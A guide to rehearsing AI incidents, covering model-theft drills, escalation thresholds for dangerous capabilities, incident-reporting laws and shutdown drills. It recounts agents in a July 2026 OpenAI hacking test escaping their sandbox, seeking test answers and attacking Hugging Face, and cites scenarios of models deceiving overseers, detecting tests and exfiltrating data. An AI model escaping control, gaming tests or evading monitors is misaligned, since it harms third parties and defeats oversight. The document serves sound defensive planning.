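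In the log drill, the team has to find out who has read a model file in the past 90 days. Beforehand, the observer arranges three harmless reads, one of them through the cloud provider. The team passes if it finds all three within an hour. If the provider needs two days to send its records, the company should negotiate faster access now. Because advanced intrusions can last for years, the team should also request a record from a year ago to check whether it still exists.

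The fourth drill covers out-of-band communication, which means using a channel that does not depend on systems an intruder may control. A second chat service isn't enough if people log in to it with their company account or read it on a company laptop. Responders need separate accounts on separate phones, set up in advance, and a printed list of numbers. They also need a way to recognise each other, because an intruder who has read the company's messages can imitate a colleague. Calling back on the printed number works for most people, and a spoken code word can help if someone has to use a borrowed phone.

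For this drill, the organisers tell responders to treat company chat, email, calendars and single sign-on as unavailable. The person on call has 15 minutes to gather five named people and read them a short message, which each of them repeats to the observer. Likely faults include simple oversights, such as a contact list saved only on the company drive. Somebody also has to take notes on the new channel, since the lawyers and the review will need a record. Staff should keep using the old channels for ordinary business, because a sudden silence could warn the intruder.

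### What AI incident playbooks lack

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) bases a research agenda on interviews and a workshop with experts in industry, government and civil society. Response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but were not among the ten most important priorities. The experts apparently saw them as a cheap improvement rather than the main defence.

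According to the agenda, companies can handle data leaks and privacy breaches with existing procedures, but model theft falls largely outside them, and there are no clear methods for detecting a theft, identifying who is responsible and repairing the damage. The agenda calls for exercises on model theft to find gaps in playbooks, settle who may take disruptive action and give responders practice. It also calls for separate playbooks for developers, the companies that use their models, and regulators, and for researchers to test these playbooks before many organisations adopt them. In a step towards this, the second exercise in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

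The agenda discloses that several of its authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and some of its other recommendations would expand that market. But the case for playbooks depends little on their judgement, because readers can easily check what existing guidance leaves out. RAND's 2024 report explicitly excluded planning for the harm after a theft. The agenda suggests that developers might retrain a model, restrict access to it or return to an earlier version. Those actions affect only models the developer still controls, so they might interrupt a theft but would do nothing about a copy that had already been stolen. Companies have the least guidance for the final inject, in which a stranger is already selling access to the model, so they should not drop it when an exercise runs late.

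## Rehearsing the discovery of a dangerous capability, with governments involved

When a company discovers that its own model may be dangerous, staff usually know what happened, unlike responders to a theft. They have a test score or a researcher's email, but they disagree about what it means. They can easily put off deciding because nobody has been harmed yet, and a launch date may make each day of checking expensive.

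### How the discovery looks from inside

The most orderly way to discover a dangerous capability is through the company's own tests. In this scenario, a model scores close to a capability threshold days before its release, and the testers have reasons to distrust the score. The questions may have leaked into the training data, which would make the model look more capable than it is. Or the testers may have given it poor instructions, in which case a determined user would get more out of it than they did.

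An outside researcher may also report that a model already on sale gives dangerous help when asked in an unusual way. The company then has to reproduce the result without knowing who else has found it. Unexpected behaviour after release is harder to recognise, because the signs reach different people as support requests, odd log entries and social media posts. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission reasons that such signs are often scattered and easily overwritten before a company learns of the incident. Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) points out that after OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, developers quickly found similar incidents that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed.

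*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictional scenario in which tests show that a new model is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. The model can also detect when it is being tested, so the scientists trust later results less. The developer uses the model internally anyway, because it fears that a less careful competitor will build a similar one. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to contact. An exercise can easily include each of these problems.

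### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a company tests its models on 100 biology tasks and has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can solve 60% or more. Its new model solves 57. Chance alone can move such a score by about ten points in either direction, so without other information there is about a one in four chance that the model's true success rate is at least 60%. The company could raise an alarm about a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. The table shows how often each mistake would happen under three rules.

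| Rule | Chance of missing a model that truly solves 60% | Chance of a needless alarm about a model that truly solves 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, alarm at 60 solved | 46% | 3% |
| 100 tasks, alarm at 52 solved | 4% | 38% |
| 400 tasks, alarm at 224 solved | 5% | 1% |

Lowering the alarm threshold on the same 100 tasks catches nearly all the dangerous models but flags more than a third of the harmless ones. A longer test reduces both errors, so the practical question is often whether the launch can be delayed to run one. These figures assume that the tasks measure the right skill and are independent, since twenty versions of one task show little more than a single version does.

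A false alarm delays a useful product, and officials who have warned hospitals about a danger that did not exist may be slower to act next time. Missing a real danger can lead to deaths. The company cannot recall published weights. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but users keep whatever they have learned from it.

If the longer test would delay the launch by three days at $10 million a day, waiting costs $30 million. With a one in four chance that the model is over the threshold and a 95% chance that the test would show it, waiting is worthwhile if releasing such a model would do more than $126 million of harm on average (30 / (0.25 × 0.95)). Harm would average about that much if one release in eight led to a $1 billion disaster, but that rate is far from certain for a model so close to the threshold. For a $100 billion disaster, one release in about 800 would be enough.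 People who disagree about the delay may therefore agree about the test but differ over how bad the worst case is, so a facilitator should ask them for estimates of both.

### What European officials did without triggers

Governments have to classify the same events with less information. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a crisis that unfolded in two turns.

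In the first turn, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. In the second turn, a competitor's model with the same abilities and few safety constraints became available with open weights, so the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

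The officials had not agreed on when AI-enabled attacks would count as a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them, including its possibly biased assessment of the risk. National agencies didn't know how exposed power companies, hospitals and similar services were, so the officials could not decide which to protect first. International negotiations moved too slowly to help, and participants argued over whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries.

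They concluded that governments should agree on escalation thresholds beforehand and build their own technical capacity. They wanted developers to share information in a structured way, and suggested using public funding and procurement as leverage. They found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence.

Officials in three countries raised the same problems, but they all faced the same scenario, and officials given no independent evidence will naturally ask for some. RAND describes no session in which officials had triggers, so the exercises cannot show how much time triggers would save. The officials' dependence on developers is realistic, however. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* argues that Europe has legal authority over AI companies but, unlike Britain, no trusted body that can test sensitive models.

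An exercise could measure this dependence. Developers and officials would sit in separate rooms and communicate only by written message. Afterwards, the organisers would compare what the developers and officials knew at each decision. They could also give half of the government groups written triggers and see which groups acted sooner, and whether they acted correctly.

### Escalation thresholds

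Wasil and colleagues had recommended agreed triggers and regular government drills two years earlier. The scheme below is a proposal for a developer and uses the invented biology test. Each level has its own actions, as the emergency classes at American nuclear plants do.

| Level | Trigger | What follows without further debate |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The model solves 52 of 100 tasks, or an outsider sends a working example of dangerous help | Staff save the evidence, a second team starts a longer test, and the head of safety hears the same day |
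| Hold | The model solves 224 of 400 tasks, or two qualified experts still disagree after 24 hours | Nobody launches the model or widens access to it, and the company tells its government contact |
| Emergency | Outsiders can use the capability in a released model, or somebody has done harm with it | The incident commander restricts the model, and the company warns the authorities and likely targets |

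Disagreement between experts counts as a trigger because it may be the only fact available before the launch date. Without that rule, a company can keep seeking another expert's opinion until that date has passed.

A government needs triggers that it can observe for itself, because a trigger based on a developer's test scores would still leave it dependent on the developer. For example, a national crisis group might meet whenever attacks using AI interrupt care at three hospitals in a week, or cut off water or electricity anywhere.

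Fixed triggers can also do harm. People may wait for the exact number while an obvious danger grows, or adjust a test so that the model stays below it. Anyone involved in the response should be able to raise the level without a trigger. When the evidence meets a trigger, only the chief executive should be able to keep the lower level, and the board should receive the reasons in writing the same day.

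### What other exercises have tested

CISA's first AI exercise, in June 2024, involved more than 50 experts from organisations including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, the FBI and the National Security Agency. They practised sharing information about a cyber incident involving a system that used AI, but did not have to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. The press release consists mostly of statements from participating companies and gives no findings. CISA has since posted the scenario, but its page on the series gives no results for either of its two exercises.

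The simulation in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) came closer to the moment of discovery. At a symposium in Washington in April 2025, participants received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI developer might have lost control of a system. They played American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's. The scenario then added foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had developed artificial general intelligence.

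One participant said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive one. The institute concluded that existing crisis procedures may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. That may well be true, but its account doesn't give the number of participants, the decisions they made or the time those decisions took. The exercise also combined so many crises that it would be hard to tell which one caused the difficulty. An exercise meant to test how people verify a report should leave out the other three complications.

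RAND has run a larger series in the United States. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten exercises with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs of a different scenario with a simulated committee of the National Security Council. These exercises, like the FlowGPT sessions, prepare governments for a crisis that has already begun. Developers and officials also need to rehearse the days before a model's release, when a delay may be enough to prevent harm.

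### What the law requires companies to report

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident", which all three define in the same way. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to model weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
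- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

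The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies may sign to meet that duty, sets reporting deadlines according to the harm.

| Rules | In force | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Since 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovering the incident |
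| New York | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Illinois | Mostly from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
| EU code | AI Act duties since August 2025 | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

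In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An analysis for the California Assembly confirms California's two deadlines, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois deadlines. New York developers can amend a report when they learn more, under the act's section on deadlines (New York State Legislature, *Reporting*, 2026). New York opened its portal for large developers on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

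Under the EU code, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The first report must cover the dates, the harm, the model and the chain of events, but the company may state that it doesn't yet know some of these details. MLex (2025) reported that the Commission had published a template, which organisers can use in an exercise.

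An event may have to be reported under one set of rules but not another. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is injured, a company that has signed the EU code has five days to report it, but the theft does not meet the American states' definition. A pre-release test showing that a model has crossed a capability threshold would normally trigger none of these deadlines, because no incident has occurred yet.

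Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticise this gap. Three of the states' four categories require actual harm, and the fourth combines several conditions that may be impossible to establish without an investigation. They argue that even the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models may not have been reportable. A mandatory report need contain little more than a date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law, which the company had previously opposed.

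Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected events, advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security, including those in unreleased models. A company could send a brief notice first and a full report later. However, wider duties could give companies a reason to test less if only risk assessments trigger a report and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum requirements and let companies combine and anonymise some reports.

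From January 2027, New York will separately require large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, with results, by the time they launch a model. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about such risks, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, less than a single day's delay would cost in the biology example. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

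### A late result before a launch

This exercise takes three hours. The participants are the heads of safety, testing and sales, two biology experts, a lawyer, the person who deals with governments and an executive who can speak for the company. A real official should play the government if possible. The launch is set for Thursday at 9:00, but a longer test of 400 tasks won't finish until Saturday at noon.

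Before the exercise, the company has to decide who may delay a launch. A sensible rule lets the head of safety, or a deputy, delay it for up to 72 hours without anyone's approval. Only the chief executive can end the delay early or extend it, after reading both experts' written views. The head of sales can explain what the delay costs but has no vote. Because this rule could let one person cost the company $30 million by mistake, the board should review every delay afterwards. It should also review every time an expert asked for a delay and did not get one.

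| Exercise minute (scenario time) | Inject | Decision it should force | Good performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Mon. 16:00) | A late biology test shows that the new model solved 57 of 100 tasks. The previous model solved 31 | Which level applies? | The group declares a review and saves the evidence before anyone repeats the test |
| 25 (Mon. 17:30) | One expert says that the answers to 12 of the solved tasks were in the training data. The other gave the model better instructions for 15 failed tasks, and it solved 9 | Is the true score higher or lower? | Somebody applies both corrections and finds that the score is over the threshold |
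| 45 (Tue. 9:00) | The head of sales says that a rival will launch on Wednesday and that each day of delay costs $10 million | Who may delay the launch? | The head of safety delays it until Sunday and logs the reason |
| 60 (Tue. 14:00) | An official emails to ask for the score, the tasks and the model's answers by 18:00 | What should the company share? | Somebody calls back on a known number, gives the level and both experts' estimates, and offers a secure viewing of the answers |
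| 80 (Wed. 10:00) | An outside researcher writes that the previous model, already on sale, can solve one of the tasks | Are customers already using a dangerous model? | The group tries to reproduce the result, asks who else knows, and alerts the people who could restrict that model |
| 100 (Wed. 15:00) | The draft report for the launch contains the sentence "No test reached a threshold" | May the company publish this? | The lawyer and the head of testing replace it with an account of the disagreement |
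| 115 (Thu. 8:00) | The longer test is half finished, with 113 of 200 tasks solved. Sales proposes launching today with stronger filters | Launch, launch with limits, or wait? | The group waits, or launches only if it has evidence that the filters would be adequate for a model over the threshold |

The exercise centres on the second inject. Removing the 12 leaked tasks leaves 45 solved out of 88, or 51%, while counting the nine extra successes instead gives 66 out of 100. Each expert has a sound reason for a different answer, and a group that averages the two results gets about 59%, just under the threshold. Applying both corrections gives 54 out of 88, or 61%. That figure is also uncertain, but it leaves the group without an easy reason to launch.

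The last inject has more than one acceptable answer. A company that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can treat it as if it had. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before establishing that the model needed them. A company can do this only if the stronger safeguards are ready and tested, so the group should ask to see the test results.

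The facilitator then reveals Saturday's result, which should vary between sessions. It could be 238 out of 400, which is above the trigger, or 212, which is well below it. The most useful result may be 222, which is two tasks short of the trigger. The group then has to decide with no further evidence coming. Evaluators should judge how the group reached its decision, since they won't know whether the model is safe either.

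The lawyer should also say aloud which reporting deadlines have started. In this version none has, although the company may still choose to give an early warning. In another version, the outside researcher's report arrives with news that criminals have used the released model to disable a power grid. The company must then work out whether the disruption counts as serious and irreversible under the EU code, and whether anyone's life is in imminent danger. New York requires large developers to name three contacts, so the official can call all three during the exercise and record how long each takes to answer.

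### Saving the evidence before settling on an explanation

Once a senior person has said "it's probably leaked test questions", colleagues tend to look for leaked questions. They may also destroy evidence without meaning to, because repeating a test can overwrite the first result. Somebody with no role in the launch should therefore make a read-only copy before anyone tries to explain the score. It should contain:

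- the exact version of the model, its safety filters and the tools it could use
- the instructions, tasks and settings
- every answer, including failed and interrupted attempts
- the grading rules, and each grader's marks
- the original message, if the report came from outside

The log should have separate columns for what people observed and how they explain it. For example, "the model solved task 14 after two attempts" is an observation, and "the model had memorised task 14" is an explanation. Before they talk to each other, each expert writes down the most likely explanation, a rough probability and a result that would change their mind. The report to the executive gives both views, because averaging them would hide the disagreement that triggered the hold.

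Keeping every result also prevents a team from repeating a test until the score is reassuring. If a model truly solves 60% of tasks, a single run of 100 tasks has a 46% chance of scoring below 60%. With three independent runs, the chance that at least one scores below 60% rises to 84%. A team that reports only its lowest score will usually clear a model it should have stopped, even if nobody intended to deceive.

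An evaluator can test all this an hour into the exercise by asking for the model's answer to task 14 in the original run. If nobody can find it within ten minutes, the step fails. The evidence will also be useful later, because the EU code calls for an analysis of the inputs and outputs that led to a serious incident and requires companies to keep their documentation for at least five years.

### Leaving out the dangerous details

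In the injects for this exercise, the organisers can refer to "task 14" and state whether the model solved it, without describing the task. The experts can still argue about leaked answers, instructions and sample size, which affect the score. For the evidence drill, the organisers can use a harmless set of questions on baking or car repair, with an invented threshold. Staff then handle real files, graders and logs without anyone creating a dangerous document.

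This leaves out the argument experts would have in a real case about whether an answer would work in a laboratory. A few specialists who already have access to such material can practise that separately, in the secure room where they normally work, and give the main group only their conclusion and how confident they are in it. A biologist from outside the planning team should read all the other papers beforehand and remove anything that would help an attacker, including hints about which subjects the model is best at.

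The official's request at 14:00 tests whether people keep to these limits under pressure. Refusing to share anything would recreate the dependence that troubled the European officials. Emailing the model's answers could spread the information the company is trying to contain. The company can give the official the level, the two estimates, the main uncertainties and the time of the next update. A government specialist can then inspect the answers on the company's machine and advise the official independently. The two sides should test this arrangement in advance with a harmless file, to find out whether the specialist has the right clearance, can get into the building and knows whom to ask for on a Saturday.

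After the exercise, the company can give other developers and governments a version of the scenario with invented figures, so that they can run it too and compare how long each group took to decide. One precedent is *AI & Cyber* (2025), the facilitator's briefing for a French exercise on attacks against AI systems. The briefing is marked "Do not distribute to the players", but ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, has since published it.

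## Rehearsing the shutdown or rollback of an AI system

When a company decides that a model is too dangerous to keep running, an order to "shut it down" can mean anything from turning off web browsing to cutting the power to a data centre, and staff may interpret it differently. In an exercise, the company can settle which action it means and find out whether staff can carry it out.

### Six ways to stop

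The table runs roughly from mild to severe. The third column is a proposal, based on the idea that junior staff should be free to order any action that causes little disruption and is easy to undo.

| Action | What depends on it | Who may order it | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict a feature | Customers' products that use the feature | Engineer on call | Turn it back on, first for a few users |
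| Roll back to an earlier version | Products tuned to the newer version | Incident commander | Move traffic back in steps |
| Revoke customer access | Every business that uses the model, including agents in the middle of a task | Engineer on call for one account, chief executive or deputy for all | Restore access group by group |
| Stop internal agents | The company's own research and coding, and perhaps its incident response | Engineer on call | Restart each job after checking what it was doing |
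| Halt a training run | The release schedule, and all work since the last saved copy | Incident commander | Resume from a saved copy made before the problem began |
| Power down a cluster | Everything else that runs there, and evidence held in memory | Incident commander, after asking what else runs there | Start machines in stages |

The order is only rough. Stopping internal agents may not affect customers, while a rollback can be dangerous if the earlier version lacks a safety fix. The cost of halting a training run depends on how often the company saves its progress. If a run costs $100,000 an hour and the company saves a copy every three hours, a halt at a random moment wastes an average of 90 minutes of work, or $150,000, plus the time to restart.

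*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out an early framework of this kind. It recommended that developers prepare measures short of full shutdown, such as restricting particular users or features, and plan how to carry them out and recover afterwards. Governments and researchers have since taken up similar ideas. China issued emergency guidelines for generative AI in September 2025. They define four levels of severity and four phases of response, from prevention to recovery, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

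In June 2026, Anthropic disabled its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer to comply with a US government order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's other models kept running, but it could not reverse the decision alone. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic on the matter, according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

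An order to suspend a model for only some users is worth rehearsing, because a company that cannot reliably tell those users apart from the rest has to cut off everyone. The order may also affect the people carrying it out. For example, an order covering foreign nationals would stop some on-call engineers from using the model just when they need it for their work. Organisers can simulate this by forbidding a few randomly chosen responders to use the model.

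### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. The agents were built on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had confined the models to an isolated environment. The agents got out and looked for the answers to the test. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, according to an independent review described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

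OpenAI's August technical report describes several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who led the early July response did not know how significant this was. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

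Late on 4 July, the agents' activity brought down a shared software server. The next day, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weakness the agents had used. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and a day later the agents were back on the internet by another route.

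Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The company explained in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that its AI-assisted monitoring had connected the warning signs. Its staff, who did not yet know whose agents had attacked them, closed the weaknesses, replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and informed law enforcement.

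OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the test runs. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. When they told Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI blocked the test completely that day and announced its role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

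By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using that family of research models was shut down. On 29 July, they found one more version, which had little traffic, and shut that down too.

### What an exercise should have tested

The decision on 27 June would make a good exercise because the alert had an innocent explanation. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. The question was whether they were still hacking only where they were allowed to, and an evaluator can record whether anyone asks it. Pausing an internal test is also far less disruptive than withdrawing a product, so the engineer on call needs much less evidence to justify it.

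OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers the page. If the 30-minute rule had applied on 19 July, responders would have paused the agents by about 12:33. They actually began pausing them 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords, and took control of machines in a research cluster.

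Responders can apply a rule like this only if they know what to pause. The alert on 19 July concerned unusual use of accounts on a server, and OpenAI linked it to the hacking test later. A drill should therefore begin with an alert that names an account or a machine, and the organizers should time how long the engineer takes to find the run behind it. OpenAI is developing a tool to find and halt such runs across the company, and the tool would need to be tested in the same drill.

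Better detection alone might not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, because staff already had an alert two weeks before it and let the run continue. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but this may be optimistic because the company improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident.

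Stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough either. OpenAI paused its hacking tests after the server failed, but the agents escaped again a day after the restart. Most exercises end when the team has stopped the system, but this one should continue until somebody asks to restart it. Before agreeing, the team should be able to explain the cause, and somebody who did not make the repair should try to escape by a different route. The team should also ask other groups whether they have seen anything similar. Asking might have brought the observations from May to light. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. When it published this on 26 August, its largest planned training run of one important type was still on hold.

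The version found on 29 July shows how hard it is to stop every copy of a model. If a company has 40 copies in use and each independently has a 98% chance of being on the company's inventory, the chance that the inventory is complete is 45% (0.98⁴⁰). Organisers can test the search for copies by placing a harmless one under an old project name in another team's account and seeing whether it is found.

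OpenAI and Hugging Face each held evidence that the other needed, but they did not make the connection in their first conversation. An exercise with a partner company can reproduce this by giving one side a list of stolen credentials and the other the name of an unfamiliar server. The evaluator then times how long they take to link the two. Both companies should agree in advance which security contact to call and what each may share before its lawyers finish their review.

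Soon after the incident, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that the public could not yet answer, including how long detection and mitigation had taken. OpenAI later answered most of them in a report. About eight days passed between the first intrusion into Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to act. The first stop came five and a half hours after that alert, and ten days passed before the last known version was shut down. An evaluator should record the same three intervals in an exercise, whether or not the law would require the company to report such an incident.

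### Finding scenarios with hazard analysis

Drills based only on past incidents will mostly rehearse known problems. Hazard analysis is a more systematic way to look for new ones. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method engineers use in aviation, rail and other dangerous industries, to an AI agent that does research inside its developer's company.

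The analyst first lists the losses that the company wants to avoid, such as the theft of secret code, and the situations that could lead to them. Second, the analyst draws a diagram of who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. Third, for each order, the analyst asks what would happen if nobody gave it, if somebody gave it when they shouldn't, or if it came at the wrong time or lasted for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out how each of these errors could come about. The cause may be a broken part, a false assumption, or a conflict between two people who are both doing their jobs.

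The table applies the four questions to an order to stop an AI system. The events of June and July 2026 include an example of each error, although the second example is disputed.

| Error | Example from 2026 | Scenario for an exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the order | On 27 June, staff let the hacking test continue | The alert has a plausible innocent explanation |
| Somebody gives it needlessly | Anthropic argued that the June order rested on a minor weakness | The only evidence is a demonstration that nobody has reproduced |
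| It comes too late | On 19 July, the first stop came more than five hours after the alert | The alert names a server but not the run that is using it |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July and the agents escaped again | Engineers have fixed one fault, and the head of sales asks to restore the service |

An exercise could use one of Mylius's scenarios directly. A team detects an agent trying to send out secret data but delays the shutdown because the company wants to finish an urgent research project. The team believes closer monitoring will be enough, and security staff lack the authority to overrule the research leaders. In the exercise, the head of research asks the on-call engineer to wait two more hours. The engineer passes the exercise if she stops the agent anyway, and she should know without looking it up that she is allowed to.

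The evidence that STPA finds problems that other methods miss is encouraging but limited. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's systems. Google would probably have had at least four fewer major incidents if it had known of these defects earlier, though that judgement was made with hindsight. Mylius also acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same causes, and nobody has compared exercises based on STPA with those based on ordinary brainstorming. Still, a company can try STPA by analysing only the shutdown order, which should take a small group an afternoon.

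### What live tests add

A scenario on paper includes only the connections between systems that its writers know about. Some large internet companies therefore deliberately cause failures in their own live systems. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes Google's annual disaster recovery tests, which run for several days and involve the whole company. The organisers break real systems and forbid some experts and leaders to help, to find out whether everyone else can manage. The tests exposed technical problems and also simple ones, such as music playing to everyone on an emergency conference call after one participant put the line on hold.

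Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 shows the value and limits of live tests. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were offline for about six hours. In *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021), Facebook explained that a command given during routine maintenance had disconnected its data centres around the world. A bug had stopped a checking tool from blocking the command. The outage also disabled many of the tools engineers would normally have used to fix it, so the company had to send people to the data centres, where strict security slowed them down.

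Facebook had long held "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It had never simulated losing the network that connects all its data centres, so nobody had discovered that the repair tools would fail along with it. The drills still helped with the recovery, because staff had practised bringing services back gradually. Switching everything back on at once could have caused new crashes and a dangerous jump in electricity use.

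An AI company could have the same problem if its engineers use its own models to search logs, write commands or carry out a rollback. Stopping every copy of the model would then disable the tools they need to finish the shutdown or reverse it. Responders would discover this within minutes in a live test that barred them from using any of the company's models. They may miss it in a discussion, because people forget how many of their tools use a model.

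### From a discussion to a full test

Live tests can cause the outages they are meant to prevent, so a company should build up to them. The proposed programme uses a rollback as its example because customers still get a service during one.

| Stage | What the team does | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Talk through the order | Participants say who gives it, who carries it out and what else would stop | Everyone names the same people, and the company has told the owners of every affected system |
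| Practise on a copy | Engineers roll back and restore a copy of the service with artificial traffic | Three runs in a row succeed, including one led by a deputy |
| Stop a small share of real traffic | Engineers move 1% of requests to the earlier version for ten minutes, then back | Errors and delays stay within limits, and the service returns to normal |
| Full timed test | Engineers move all requests at an announced quiet hour, then back | The newer version stops answering within the target time, and nobody finds a copy still running |

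If the service handles two million requests an hour, the third stage affects about 3,300 of them. A fault that strikes one request in a thousand at random has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in that sample, so even this small test is good at finding common faults. But it will miss a shortage of machines. If the servers for the earlier version can handle only 60% of the traffic, a 1% test will succeed and a full rollback will fail. The team should therefore move 5%, 20% and then 50% of requests before moving them all.

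The other kinds of shutdown need different live tests. Engineers can halt a small training run, stop one team's agents or power down one section of a cluster. Revoking every customer's access is harder to test, because a successful test causes an outage. A company can avoid this by testing on a model it is about to retire, since customers will already have moved to a newer one. Instead of phasing the old model out gradually, the company can order the shutdown at an announced time and measure how long the last copy takes to stop responding.

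A model may detect that it is in a rehearsal, so its good behaviour when staff stop it in a test is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real emergency.

### When to abort a live test

The team should test the way back before it tests the stop, because otherwise it may be unable to abort. It should not begin at all if the earlier version has a known dangerous flaw. Before any test with real traffic, the control cell writes down the conditions for aborting, for example:

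- a real incident begins, at the company or at a customer that depends on the model
- the share of failed requests stays at twice its normal level for two minutes
- a customer reports a risk to somebody's health or safety
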